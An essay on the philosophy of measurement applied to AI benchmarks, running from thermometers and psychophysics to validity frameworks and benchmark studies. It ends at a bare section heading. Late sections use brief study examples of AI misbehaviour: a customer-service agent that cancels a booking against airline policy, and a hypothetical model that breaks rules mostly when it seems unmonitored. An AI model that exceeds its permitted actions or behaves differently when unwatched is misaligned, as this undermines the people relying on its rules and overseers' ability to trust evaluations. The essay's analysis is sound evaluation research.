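In 1772, Jean-André De Luc published an early attempt to find out which liquid made the most accurate thermometer. He mixed hot and cold water in known proportions and calculated how warm each mixture ought to be. On a scale where water boils at 80, a mixture that should have been at 40 gave 38.6 on the mercury thermometer, 33.7 on the alcohol one and 19.2 on the water one. Mercury seemed the most accurate. However, De Luc's calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree it rises. The chemist John Dalton disputed this, and nobody could check it without a reliable thermometer.

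In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers without knowing the true temperature, by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made of different glass disagreed. When an air thermometer showed 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal glass read 360.5 °C and one made of ordinary glass read 354 °C. Air thermometers agreed much more closely. Regnault filled two of them with air at different densities, and they stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other up to 340 °C. He needed no theory of heat for this test, and his only real assumption was that a physical property can't have two values in the same situation.

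Passing the test didn't prove that air thermometers were right, because an instrument can be consistently wrong. A thermometer filled with a different gas differed from the air thermometer by almost 3 degrees near 320 °C. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* stresses that Regnault had no final proof and at some point had to judge the agreement good enough to build on.

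His apparatus used mercury thermometers, the type he had discredited, to measure the temperature of the air in some thin connecting tubes. According to the NYU notes, this was legitimate because the tubes held so little air that an error there hardly affected the result, and because mercury thermometers agreed well at low temperatures. The case shows how people can get out of the circle without a perfect starting point, by using a flawed instrument where its flaws do little harm and building a better one with it.

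According to Tal, people began with a rough ordering of things from hot to cold. Thermoscopes, which showed changes in warmth, and later thermometers made the concept of temperature more precise. This allowed more exact tests of theories, which in turn led to better standards. Through this process, which Chang calls *epistemic iteration*, people worked out what temperature is while also working out what counts as measuring it.

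An evaluator could copy the early steps in measuring temperature. To apply Regnault's test to helpfulness, the evaluator could have two groups of physicians independently write rubrics for the same medical questions, then check whether both rubrics rank the models in the same order. If the rankings differed, the rubrics would not both be measuring the same kind of helpfulness. If they matched, the evaluator could then check whether the gaps between the models' scores matched too.

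Tal doubts that this kind of iteration will work for questionnaires about well-being, where ethical considerations that vary with context help decide whether a questionnaire asks about the right thing. Qualities that consist in somebody's response present another difficulty. Once thermometers were good enough, scientists could tell a person with cold hands that the water only felt hot. An evaluator can't correct a reader about whether a reply was reassuring, if being reassuring just means that readers feel reassured. Helpfulness leaves more room for correction, because a reader can be wrong about having been helped.

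### The objection that some qualities have no amounts

All of this assumes that there is an amount of helpfulness to find. In 1860 the German scientist Gustav Fechner made the same assumption about sensations, and the argument that followed lasted nearly a century. Fechner relied on just noticeable differences, the smallest changes in a stimulus that a person can detect. Suppose that a listener notices a sound getting stronger only when its intensity rises by 10%. The noticeable steps then run from 100 to 110 to 121 and so on. Fechner assumed that each step adds the same amount of sensation, which gives

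S = k log(I / I₀),

where S is the strength of the sensation, I the intensity of the stimulus, I₀ the faintest intensity that the listener can detect and k a constant.

Johannes von Kries, one of Fechner's first critics, argued that it made no sense to call the steps equal. He found the idea that one pain could be exactly ten times as strong as another "simply unfathomable", and compared Fechner's project to asking what length is equal to a second. The psychologist Edwin Boring later named this kind of argument the *quantity objection*.

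The quantity objection goes further than the common complaint that rating scales are crude. It holds that a sensation has no underlying quantity to measure. A crowd does have one, because even if a witness can tell only that one crowd was larger than another, each contained some number of people that a better method would have found. Larroulet Philippi therefore describes the objection as a claim about the attribute itself, which no improvement in instruments could answer.

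He thinks some versions of it fail quickly. Boring summarized it by saying that a strong sensation isn't made up of weaker ones in the way that a heavy weight may be made up of lighter ones. But temperature isn't made up that way either, since half a cup of coffee is as hot as the whole cup, and temperature is still a quantity. Von Kries's appeal to what people can conceive isn't decisive, since Fechner evidently could conceive of amounts of sensation. The most plausible version comes from the psychologist Joel Michell, whose argument runs roughly as follows.

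1. If an attribute is a quantity, the differences between its degrees are all of the same kind. The difference between 1 cm and 2 cm and the difference between 2 cm and 4 cm are both lengths, and one is twice the other.
2. Differences of unlike kinds are not greater than, less than or equal to one another.
3. In psychological attributes such as abilities and attitudes, the differences between degrees are of unlike kinds.
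4. These attributes therefore have an order but no amounts.
5. No instrument can find amounts that don't exist, so no future instrument will quantify them.

Michell's main example is a scale of how independently elderly people can live. It lists twelve abilities, including climbing stairs, bathing, dressing and bladder control, which people typically lose in a certain order. Someone who can do everything a neighbour can, and one more thing, is more independent than the neighbour. But losing the ability to climb stairs is a different kind of loss from losing the ability to bathe, and Michell sees no single quantity of "independence" that both reduce. He says the same of mathematics tests, in which the hard questions require different knowledge from the easy ones, not just more of it.

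The third premise seems to fit helpfulness well. Explaining the life expectancy figure to the worried 28-year-old improves a reply in one way, and recommending an echocardiogram improves it in another. The hypothetical rubric gives them 7 and 5 points, but Michell would presumably say that its writer did not discover these values, because there is no fact about how much helpfulness each contributes.

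One of Larroulet Philippi's two main replies is that attributes defined in Michell's way often don't have an order. If two people lose their abilities in different sequences, each may be able to do something the other can't, and then neither is more independent, but they aren't equal either. The same problem arises with the two replies to the 28-year-old. Each met a criterion in the hypothetical rubric that the other missed, so the definition doesn't rank them. This argument can also count against measuring helpfulness, because an evaluator who accepted Michell's definition could neither rank the two replies nor measure how helpful each one is.

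More importantly, optimists don't have to accept the definition. Michell treats independence as nothing more than the list of abilities. Many psychometricians, specialists in psychological measurement, instead treat an attribute as a hypothetical property that explains how people perform on the items in a test. A cause that varies only in amount can have different kinds of effects. A rise in temperature first softens butter and later burns it, but nobody concludes that temperature is ordinal. So the third premise may be true of the items in a test but false of the attribute that explains performance on them.

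Larroulet Philippi insists that optimists must use the hidden quantity they postulate, since anyone can postulate one. His model is the measurement of earthquakes. Before 1935, seismologists graded earthquakes on scales that, like a rubric, combined varied items, such as how many people felt the shaking, whether plaster fell and whether the ground cracked. Charles Richter chose a single effect, the largest swing recorded by one type of seismometer. He provisionally defined magnitude as the force behind the differences in that swing that remained after he had allowed for everything else that affected it. He corrected for distance, and used only earthquakes and instruments in Southern California to keep the geology roughly constant.

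This definition implied predictions that could turn out false. Instruments in different places should give the same earthquake the same magnitude, and the ratio between the swings from two earthquakes should be the same at every distance. When Richter and others later tried to extend the scale beyond California, they found problems that led to discoveries about earthquakes and better ways of measuring their size.

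The Lexile programme for reading ability has some of the same features. It calculates a question's difficulty from the average sentence length and the rarity of the words. Researchers can then test whether a pupil gets the same ability score from easy questions as from hard ones, and whether the ratio between two pupils' odds of answering correctly stays constant as the questions get harder. Larroulet Philippi doesn't claim that Lexile has quantified reading ability. He regards such programmes as exceptions in a field that, according to critics he cites, mostly applies off-the-shelf statistical models without a theory of what it is measuring. If the critics are right, he says, the optimists' position currently has no support.

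A similar programme for helpfulness would have to predict the effects of helpfulness in numbers. An evaluator might propose that a more helpful reply raises the odds that a reader takes the right next step, after allowing for what the reader already knew. Two models could then answer the same medical questions for calm readers and for frightened ones. If the ratio of one model's odds to the other's was the same in both groups, that would be some evidence for a single quantity. If one model did better with calm readers and the other with frightened ones, a single number could not describe how helpful either model was. Even a successful programme would measure only the part of helpfulness that affects what readers do next, and would miss other effects, such as whether they slept that night. The quantity objection doesn't show that such a programme must fail, but no predictions of this sort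 follow from a total of rubric points, so the total gives no reason to think that the programme would succeed.

### A test that needs only rankings

Norman Campbell, a physicist who took part in the dispute over Fechner, thought that measurement had to rest on an operation like joining rods end to end, and nobody can join sensations. *Representational Measurement Theory*, a survey of work in the field since 1950, agrees with sceptics that the classical physical models mostly don't suit psychology, but concludes that sound psychological measurement is still possible. The best-known alternative is *conjoint measurement*, a theory R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey published in 1964, which shows how to test whether two attributes have amounts by ranking their joint effects. For example, one can construct scales for temperature and pressure by ranking a gas's volumes at various temperatures and pressures,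 even without a scale for volume.

Here is how it might work for helpfulness. Suppose that an evaluator prepares nine replies to the same question, combining three levels of accuracy (poor, fair and good) with three levels of warmth (cold, neutral and warm). Raters only put the replies in order of helpfulness. The evaluator wants to know whether there are numbers f and g for which

helpfulness = f(accuracy) + g(warmth)

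gives the raters' order.

This requires, to begin with, that the order of accuracy doesn't depend on warmth. If a good cold reply beats a fair cold one, a good warm reply must beat a fair warm one. The same must hold with the two attributes exchanged. A stricter condition, called double cancellation, concerns trade-offs. Suppose the raters make these two judgements:

- A poor, neutral reply is more helpful than a fair, cold one. Going from cold to neutral therefore counts for more than going from poor to fair.
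- A fair, warm reply is more helpful than a good, neutral one. Going from neutral to warm therefore counts for more than going from fair to good.

If these steps have sizes that add up, going all the way from cold to warm must count for more than going all the way from poor to good, so the poor, warm reply must beat the good, cold one. The algebra is short. The two judgements say that

f(poor) + g(neutral) > f(fair) + g(cold)

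f(fair) + g(warm) > f(good) + g(neutral),

and adding them and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves

f(poor) + g(warm) > f(good) + g(cold).

Raters who could only order the replies need not agree with this last line. If they consistently put the good, cold reply first, no choice of f and g will reproduce their ranking. Agreement would be some evidence that the steps have sizes, but three levels of each attribute make a weak test, and a serious one would use more. The full theory also includes conditions that cannot be checked directly with any finite set of rankings.

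Helpfulness could easily fail the simpler requirement. Warmth probably makes an accurate reply more helpful, but it may make a dangerously wrong reply worse, because a frightened reader is more likely to trust a warm reply. Whether the warm or the cold reply ranked higher would then depend on accuracy, which would rule out the additive rule but not every other rule. Rizza describes a different rule, for rats' performance in problem-solving experiments, that adds the effects of hunger and reward and multiplies the sum by the effect of prior learning.

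Experimenters have run tests of this general kind on sensations, with mixed results. When people heard two tones and produced one of average loudness, the result depended on which tone came first, unlike an average of two numbers. In other experiments, on how people assign numbers to loudness, a similar condition did hold. Loudness is much simpler than helpfulness, yet each assumption about it needed its own experiment.

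Raters also contradict themselves, and a single inconsistent answer can violate an exact condition. Psychometricians therefore mostly use statistical models, such as the Rasch model, and some regard a good fit to the data as a probabilistic version of the same test.

### Statistics without a unit

Uher (2025), in *Statistics is not measurement*, argues that relying on model fit in this way mistakes statistics for measurement. Statistical methods find patterns in data regardless of what the data represent. The same formula gives the mean of five empathy ratings or five lottery numbers. Measurement concerns how the data were produced. On Uher's account, it has to meet two criteria: researchers must be justified in attributing the result to the property they meant to measure and to nothing else, and other people must be able to tell how much of the property the number stands for.

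A kitchen scale responds to the weight of the apples on it, and a documented chain of calibrations connects its "1 kg" to an international standard, so a buyer in another country knows how much fruit that is. ChatGPT's empathy score of 3.25 has no unit. Readers can compare it with other scores in the same study, but they can't tell how much empathy it represents. The Elo ratings in GDPval-AA are similar, because Artificial Analysis set their scale by giving one model an arbitrary number.

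Uher also criticises researchers for assuming that raters judged the quality named on the rating scale. When raters are asked how empathetic a reply was, one may respond to its tone and another to its length. Researchers won't learn this from a statistical model of the answers unless somebody investigates how the raters arrived at them.

Statistics and measurement are less distinct in physics than this suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that physical results often come from statistical analysis of many readings and assumptions about how errors are distributed. It also reports a reply from the psychometricians Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh, who say that their models start from the hypothesis that an attribute is quantitative and then test it in ways that could refute it. That answers the charge that psychometricians never test the assumption, but it does less to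 show what the raters were responding to. Uher's criticism seems right on that point, because a model can fit the ratings very well even when all the raters have been scoring length.

However, part of her case against measurement in psychology doesn't apply to AI models. She emphasises that minds change and develop, unlike the systems that metrologists study. An evaluator can keep a model's weights fixed and ask it the same question a thousand times, and it won't remember the earlier attempts. But the raters are still people, who get tired, learn from earlier examples and understand the question differently, so the part of the chain from the reply to the rating is harder to document.

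Uher compares psychometric scores to the price of apples, which depends on supply, demand and tariffs as well as on the fruit. Like that price, a model's leaderboard rating can change while the model stays the same, for example when a new rival joins the comparison. The rating can still help someone choose a model, just as a price helps a shopper.

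## How does a contested word become a defensible score?

Uher's first criterion for measurement was that researchers can justify attributing a result to the property they meant to measure. They can do this without a unit. Political scientists, for example, score countries for democracy, and when someone objects to a score, they can show which meaning of "democracy" they chose and how they derived the score from it. Robert Adcock and David Collier's *Measurement Validity* (2001) set out a standard form for this defence, which Wallach and colleagues have adapted to AI models.

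Their version has four levels. The *background concept* is everything people mean by a word such as "helpful" or "demeaning", including conflicting meanings. The *systematized concept* is one explicit definition that connects the word to observable things. The third level is the instrument, and the fourth is the measurements it produces. Four processes link the levels. Evaluators narrow the background concept to a definition (*systematization*), build an instrument that fits the definition (*operationalization*), use it on a set of outputs (*application*), and look for evidence about what the scores mean (*interrogation*). They may then use that evidence to revise the definition or the instrument.

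According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often jump from the first level to the third. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, give only broad definitions of a stereotype. The online workers who helped build them had to rely on their own understanding and could disagree over whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype, so nobody can say exactly which meaning the scores reflect.

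### Counting demeaning text

Wallach and colleagues work through the example of an evaluator who wants to know how much a chatbot's output demeans social groups. At the start, this could mean any group and any sense of "demean".

The evaluator first chooses the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Members of a religious minority could object to this choice, since even a perfect score wouldn't measure how the chatbot writes about them.

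The next step is to define the word. Wallach and colleagues use a definition from the researcher Su Lin Blodgett, which covers text with dehumanising or offensive associations and text that otherwise threatens people's sense of security or dignity. A civil libertarian might find "offensive" too broad. The definition still depends on how readers respond, so two annotators could apply it faithfully and disagree.

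The evaluator therefore looks in social psychology, sociolinguistics and anthropology for features of wording that researchers treat as marks of demeaning text. The example uses patterns such as these:

- equating a group with an animal
- recommending that people treat a group like animals
- equating a group with an object
- describing a group as having the qualities of an object
- equating a group with a disease or disorder

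This is probably the most consequential choice in the procedure, because it replaces a question about people's dignity with a question about wording. It is also the easiest to contest. People with disabilities might point out that none of the five patterns covers calling them "inspirational", which many of them find demeaning.

Finally, the evaluator decides how the patterns add up. If cⱼ(x) is the number of times that pattern j occurs in output x, then

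total = Σₓ Σⱼ cⱼ(x),

that is, every occurrence of every pattern in every output counts as 1. A sociolinguist could object that calling people vermin is worse than saying that they work like machines. The sum also ignores how the occurrences are spread out. Suppose that each of two chatbots writes 1,000 replies. One has 12 occurrences, all in a single dreadful reply, and the other has 10 occurrences in ten different replies. The first has the worse total, but a user of the second is ten times as likely to get a demeaning reply. Nor need a total of 12 be 20% more demeaning than a total of 10.

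The evaluator has made all these choices without hiring an annotator or writing any code. Wallach and colleagues think this is the main practical benefit of a separate definition. A campaigner for disabled people can read five patterns and say what is missing, but would struggle to find the same omission in a scoring script.

Operationalization involves choosing how to count linguistic patterns. The annotators could be sociolinguists, who are good at spotting such patterns; members of the three groups, who have experience of being demeaned; or online crowdworkers, who cost the least but may need more training. Any of them would need guidelines that define each pattern, with examples and counterexamples, and that settle cases such as whether "she ran like a cheetah" equates a woman with an animal. Pilot studies then show where annotators interpret the guidelines differently.

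Before applying the instrument, the evaluator has to decide which outputs to score. A company that wants to know what its customers will see should sample ordinary conversations, while one that is building a filter may learn more from attempts to provoke the chatbot. It would be misleading to advertise a score from ordinary conversations as proof that nobody can provoke the chatbot. Before the company releases the chatbot, there are no ordinary conversations to sample, and it can't just reuse messages from users of an older product, because what people type depends on the replies they have had so far. Evaluators increasingly simulate users instead, and then have to show that the simulated users behave like real ones.

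### Seven kinds of evidence

There is no answer key for demeaning text, so the evaluator can't check the total against one. Psychologists faced this problem in the 1950s. A committee of the American Psychological Association spent four years deciding what researchers should investigate before they publish a test, as Cronbach and Meehl (1955) describe in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. Some tests can be checked against an independent standard, or *criterion*. For example, a college can compare entrance exam scores with students' later grades. The committee called this predictive validity, or concurrent validity if both measures come from the same time. It added content validity, which is whether the questions fairly sample the subject, and a new term, *construct validity*, for tests of qualities such as anxiety that no single criterion captures. For these tests, Cronbach and Meehl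 wanted researchers to state how the quality should relate to other things and then check whether the scores showed those relationships.

The psychologist Samuel Messick later extended the account of validity to include the effects of testing. *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment* (1979) treated the adequacy of a test as a scientific question and the appropriateness of using it as an ethical one. *Validity* (1987) combined the two, arguing that there is only one type of validity, construct validity, which needs several lines of evidence, and that a test's consequences are among the grounds for justifying the test.

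Jacobs and Wallach drew on these traditions for a list of seven kinds of evidence, which Wallach and colleagues apply to demeaning text.

| Evidence | Question about the score | A possible sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the definition and the scores look reasonable? | A colleague notices that the patterns omit common slurs |
| Content | Does the definition cover the important ways of demeaning these groups and nothing else, and does the instrument follow it? | A bug leaves one pattern out of the total |
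| Convergent | Do the scores agree with those from another sound instrument for the same thing? | A classifier trained to find the same patterns gives very different counts |
| Discriminant | Do the scores differ from measures of other things? | The scores match a measure of hostile text almost exactly |
| Predictive | Do the scores predict something related that the instrument doesn't use? | High counts don't help to predict which users' messages mentioned the groups |
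| Hypothesis | Do the scores support what people already know about demeaning text? | The scores show no link with user complaints, although demeaning text is a common cause of them |
| Consequential | What does the measuring, or the use of the scores, do to people? | A filter based on the scores blocks advice to a disabled person who is writing about their own life |

The convergent test is the nearest equivalent to Regnault's comparison of thermometers, and it has caught real failures. Some American school districts score teachers by changes in their pupils' test results. Jacobs and Wallach describe Sarah Wysocki, a teacher who got a low score despite excellent reviews from the principal, colleagues and parents. But the test is only as good as the instrument used for comparison. The COMPAS system counts a defendant as reoffending if the police arrest them again within two years, and its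 scores would probably agree with those of other systems that use arrests. All of them would miss crimes that lead to no arrest and count arrests of innocent people.

A disagreement between instruments can also be hard to interpret. If the classifier in the table uses the same five patterns, the error is in the annotation or the classifier. If the other instrument uses a different definition, the evaluator can't tell from the scores whether the disagreement comes from the definitions of "demeaning" or from how well each instrument detects it.

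Evaluators also need to decide in advance whether the patterns *define* the construct, as Michell's list of abilities defined independence, or are *effects* of it. Effects of a common cause tend to occur together. The five signs in the Apgar score for newborn babies don't have to occur together, because the total is a summary of them. The patterns seem to define demeaning text in the same way, so it wouldn't count against the measure if chatbots that compare people to animals rarely compare them to diseases. Evaluators who decide this only after seeing the data can explain away almost any result.

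Consequential evidence is the most disputed kind. The filter that blocks a disabled user's request does harm even if the count behind it is accurate. Some theorists would say this harm is a reason not to use the count that way but has no bearing on validity. The psychologist Denny Borsboom and two colleagues argued in 2004 that a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores, which leaves no place for consequences. Their definition suits thermometers well but is harder to apply to the demeaning-text total, where the patterns define the attribute and so can't be its effects.

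None of these tests has a pass mark. Jacobs and Wallach call validity a matter of degree, and Wallach and colleagues say there is no definitive answer to how much is enough, though high-stakes uses need more.

### What happened when researchers ran the tests

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran convergent and discriminant tests on a large scale. They gave 56 benchmarks to 53 models and labelled each benchmark with the general concept it was meant to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal. After dropping four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four with formatting problems, they compared how the other 48 ranked the models. Their measure was the Spearman correlation,

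ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ n(n² − 1),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks (this form assumes no ties). For five models ranked 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one benchmark and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 on another, Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

Two benchmarks for bias should rank models similarly if they measure the same thing. But correlations among benchmarks for bias, for refusing dangerous requests and for detecting unsafe content were often near zero or negative. Benchmarks for reasoning correlated well with one another, but about as well with benchmarks for knowledge, so there was little evidence that the two labels stand for different abilities.

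Test format also mattered more than it should. In a regression predicting how similarly two benchmarks ranked models, sharing a format had a coefficient of 0.275, while sharing a concept had a coefficient of only 0.138. When Desai and colleagues classified formats only by whether they used a judge model, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the effect of a shared concept disappeared. A good score on a refusal benchmark that uses a judge model may therefore partly reflect qualities that judge models generally score highly.

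Their clearest example is BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, but it may also be bad at noticing when information is missing. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, with an average difference in correlation strength of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because that score is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

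The method can also support a benchmark's label. Desai and colleagues found support for the label of OR-Bench, which measures whether models refuse harmless requests, against each of the three alternatives they tried. They are also careful about the weak correlations among safety benchmarks. The benchmarks might be bad instruments, or good instruments for different meanings of "bias", and nobody can tell which while benchmark makers leave their meanings vague. The strong correlations among capability benchmarks are ambiguous too, because a general ability that helps with everything could produce them, and the analysis didn't adjust for one.

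### How often benchmark makers provide evidence

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how many benchmark papers contain the kind of argument that Wallach and colleagues ask for. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model cut the list to 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models.

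Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they measured. Of the definitions, 47.8% were of a contested concept, such as harmlessness, so about 41% of all the papers gave a definition that people in the field widely accept. A contested definition isn't a defect in itself, since the framework requires writing it down. The other shortcomings are harder to excuse. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 35.2% compared it with benchmarks of similar properties, which is the first step in a convergent test. To compare models, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

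Some papers reused existing questions, which can undermine validity in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score won't predict how well it performs on questions with larger numbers.

The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it ends before HealthBench appeared. Its categories also took judgement to apply, even for experts. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

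More recent figures on reporting suggest the problem persists. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the published results omitted at least one basic setting that another team would need to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so hardly any scores had been checked independently.

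Psychologists don't do much better. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to test how a measure relates to other things, so the validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown. AI evaluators who borrow the theory of validity can't assume that social scientists' own questionnaires meet its standards.

### Three meanings of "success"

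Contested definitions also affect evaluations that look quite objective. tau2-bench tests models as customer service agents that talk to a simulated customer and can change records in an airline's or a shop's database. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes a case where a customer asks to cancel a booking that the airline's policy doesn't allow customers to cancel, and the agent cancels it anyway. The benchmark's scoring fails the agent because the database ends up in the wrong state, but a judge model that reads the polite conversation passes it.

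Im divided "success" into three properties. *Task correctness* means the agent handled a legitimate request properly or refused an illegitimate one. *Policy compliance* means it followed the company's rules. *Commitment correctness* means it changed the database when it should have and left it alone when it shouldn't. Im ran 2,160 conversations, and two people independently labelled 120 of them for each property.

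The two annotators agreed on 84% of the conversations for task correctness and 75% for commitment correctness, but on only 65% for policy compliance. They then met and chose a narrower definition, under which an agent complies if the final state follows the policy, even if it made mistakes and corrected them along the way. Agreement rose to 74%, but the annotators now answered "compliant" so often that they would have agreed about 63% of the time by chance. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement above chance as a fraction of the maximum possible above chance, was still only 0.306. The annotators had systematized the concept in the middle of the experiment, and an airline's compliance officer might well reject their definition, since an agent that promises a forbidden refund and then takes it back counts as compliant.

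When the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, assessed the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2% of conversations. The low agreement casts doubt on the judge's validity. Its consistency is also weaker evidence of reliability than it looks, because much of it came from passing nearly every conversation. Im's figures imply a pass rate of about 96%, and two sets of random verdicts with that pass rate would agree about 92% of the time.

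| Share of verdicts that match the human labels | Task | Policy | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own scoring | 82% | 65% | 76% |
| Judge model | 58% | 67% | 58% |
| A rule that always answers "yes" | 57% | 69% | 56% |

Im concludes that the evaluators are "separate instruments measuring different properties". The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, at least for the judge, which did about as well as a rule that approves everything and so may not have measured any of the three properties. A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, did better on tasks and commitments, but when Im also gave it the policy document, it marked as failures 40 of the 55 conversations in which the annotators had found nothing wrong. No evaluator beat the approve-everything rule on policy compliance. Someone who reads only a single "success rate" would not know that policy compliance had gone unmeasured.

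The study is small, and both annotators worked for the same organisation (one was Im). Still, reporting the three properties separately was useful, because an average would have hidden that the annotators agreed fairly well about tasks and much less well about policy.

### Choosing a meaning

The framework's main achievement is to separate disagreements about a definition from disagreements about how well it was applied. Suppose one critic of the demeaning-text score says the annotators missed half the animal comparisons, and another says that calling disabled people "inspirational" should count. The evaluator can answer the first critic by having someone else annotate the same replies, but more annotation won't answer the second, who disputes the definition.

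But the framework doesn't determine which definition to choose. One team could count the five patterns and another could add "inspirational" to the list. Both could write careful guidelines and pass every technical check, yet rank two chatbots in opposite orders. Adcock, looking back on the work with Collier, still thinks scholars can't show that their own conception of a contested term is inherently right. In Adcock's view, they should defend it by the goals and context of their research and accept that colleagues with other goals will reasonably choose differently. That works well enough in political science, where several measures of democracy can exist side by side. But a company that needs one filter for all its users has to pick one definition, which raises the further question of who may legitimately make that choice.

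Interpretive researchers, social scientists who study how people understand their own lives, reject the approach at an earlier point. They object that a researcher's definition favours the meanings that matter to the researcher over those that matter to the people concerned. Adcock rejects some of their criticisms but concedes that the standard for measurement validity doesn't extend to interpretive research. The objection seems strong for demeaning text, because the people a text demeans have their own views about what is demeaning. Wallach and colleagues would consult those people while writing the definition, but the evaluator might not accept their views.

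Questions of meaning and method can also be hard to separate. If annotators who belong to the groups keep marking sentences that match none of the patterns, the evaluator has to either treat those marks as errors or change the definition. The evaluator can't use the guidelines to decide, because the guidelines are what is in doubt. Wallach and colleagues allow for revising the definition in response to measurement, but this means some disputes about meaning will surface only once the counting has begun.

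Wallach and colleagues also answer several more practical objections. Some researchers already check their instruments against labelled data, but Wallach and colleagues reply that this is one narrow test and that the labels may never have been validated. Others object that AI evaluation isn't social science. They reply that people use these systems for subjective, human tasks, so measuring them is a new kind of social science. Teams without the time or money for social scientists can use the framework by themselves, though Wallach and colleagues advise against it when the stakes are high. They agree that getting the field to adopt the framework would be a lot of work. Their weakest reply is to the objection that current evaluations more or less work. They say this is no longer good enough as the systems spread, but they don't show that evaluations built their way lead to better decisions.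 They also acknowledge that better measurements won't necessarily improve how companies build systems or how governments regulate them.

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) assess validity by starting with the claim someone wants to make. Suppose a model does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone could claim that it will also answer the linear algebra questions in a textbook, or that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The first claim is about a criterion, which anyone can check by giving the model the textbook questions. The second is about a construct and goes much further beyond the evidence, so it needs much more support. Bean and colleagues similarly consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for measuring school mathematics but less clearly valid for measuring logical reasoning.

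Salaudeen and colleagues think discussions of validity, including Wallach and colleagues', focus too much on whether a measurement captures the construct it was designed for. A test that fails as a measure of reasoning may still support a narrower claim. In the demeaning-text example, "the five patterns occurred 12 times in 1,000 ordinary replies" requires only accurate counting and a fair sample. "This chatbot demeans these groups less than that one" also requires a good case for the definition. "This chatbot treats disabled people with respect" needs still more support, because a chatbot could avoid all five patterns and still give disabled users worse advice.

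Narrowing the claim is often the best thing an evaluator can do, and it takes no extra work, but it isn't always possible. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act names benchmarks among the indicators for deciding whether a model poses a systemic risk, and providers of models in that category have heavier obligations. A regulator who has to make that decision can't instead make the safer claim that the model got a certain score on a certain list of questions.

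## Can a model's tendencies be measured as physical dispositions are?

A regulator who classifies a model has to judge what it would do in untested situations, including some too dangerous to test. Engineers routinely make such judgements about materials. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) want evaluators to study AI models the same way.

An untouched wine glass is fragile because it would probably break if somebody struck it hard enough. Philosophers call such a property a *disposition*, meaning that it consists in what a thing would do under given conditions. According to Voudouris and colleagues, a model's capabilities and its *propensities*, or tendencies to behave in certain ways, are both dispositions. Their view implies that something in the system and something in its situation jointly cause the behaviour, but it doesn't require them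 to explain how. A laboratory can find the force that breaks a type of glass without knowing its molecular structure, and an evaluator can likewise study a model without understanding the network inside it.

### A curve in place of a score

The evaluator's aim is to find the function

p(v | π, θ),

the probability p of a behaviour v, given a situation π and a system θ. For the glass, v is breaking, π is mainly the force of the impact, and θ stands for whatever it is about the glass that makes it break. The experimenter keeps θ fixed by testing the same kind of glass throughout, changes π step by step, and records how often v happens.

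For a capability, the relevant parts of π are the demands of the task. If v is a correct answer to an arithmetic problem, π might include the number of steps, the length of the numbers and how much carrying they require. For a propensity, the relevant parts are incentives, which change how inclined the system is to do something rather than how hard it is.

Their example of a propensity is honesty under pressure. Here v is giving practical advice that the model is supposed to withhold. They suggest varying how far the user justifies the request morally, how urgent or vulnerable the user's situation seems, and whether there are signs that someone is monitoring the conversation. They didn't run the experiment, but they use made-up figures for two models to show what it could reveal.

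| Share of replies with forbidden advice | No justification | Some justification | Strong justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, monitored | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Model A, unmonitored | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Model B, monitored | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Model B, unmonitored | 4% | 30% | 80% |

Both models break the rule 20% of the time on average. Model A does so at a constant rate, while model B does so mainly when a user gives a convincing story and the conversation seems unmonitored. An evaluator who tested only monitored conversations would report 20% for A and 2% for B, and might recommend B for unmonitored use, where it breaks the rule more often than A.

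The evaluator also has to say which system the curve describes. A fragile glass in a padded box is still fragile, though the box and glass together may survive a fall. Similarly, GPT-5.4 on its own and GPT-5.4 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians are different systems, and they got different scores on HealthBench Professional. The evaluator must also define the scale for π before testing. If "strong justification" just means whatever persuaded the model, then the finding that strong justifications persuade it is true by definition.

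### Averages, attacks and fitted abilities

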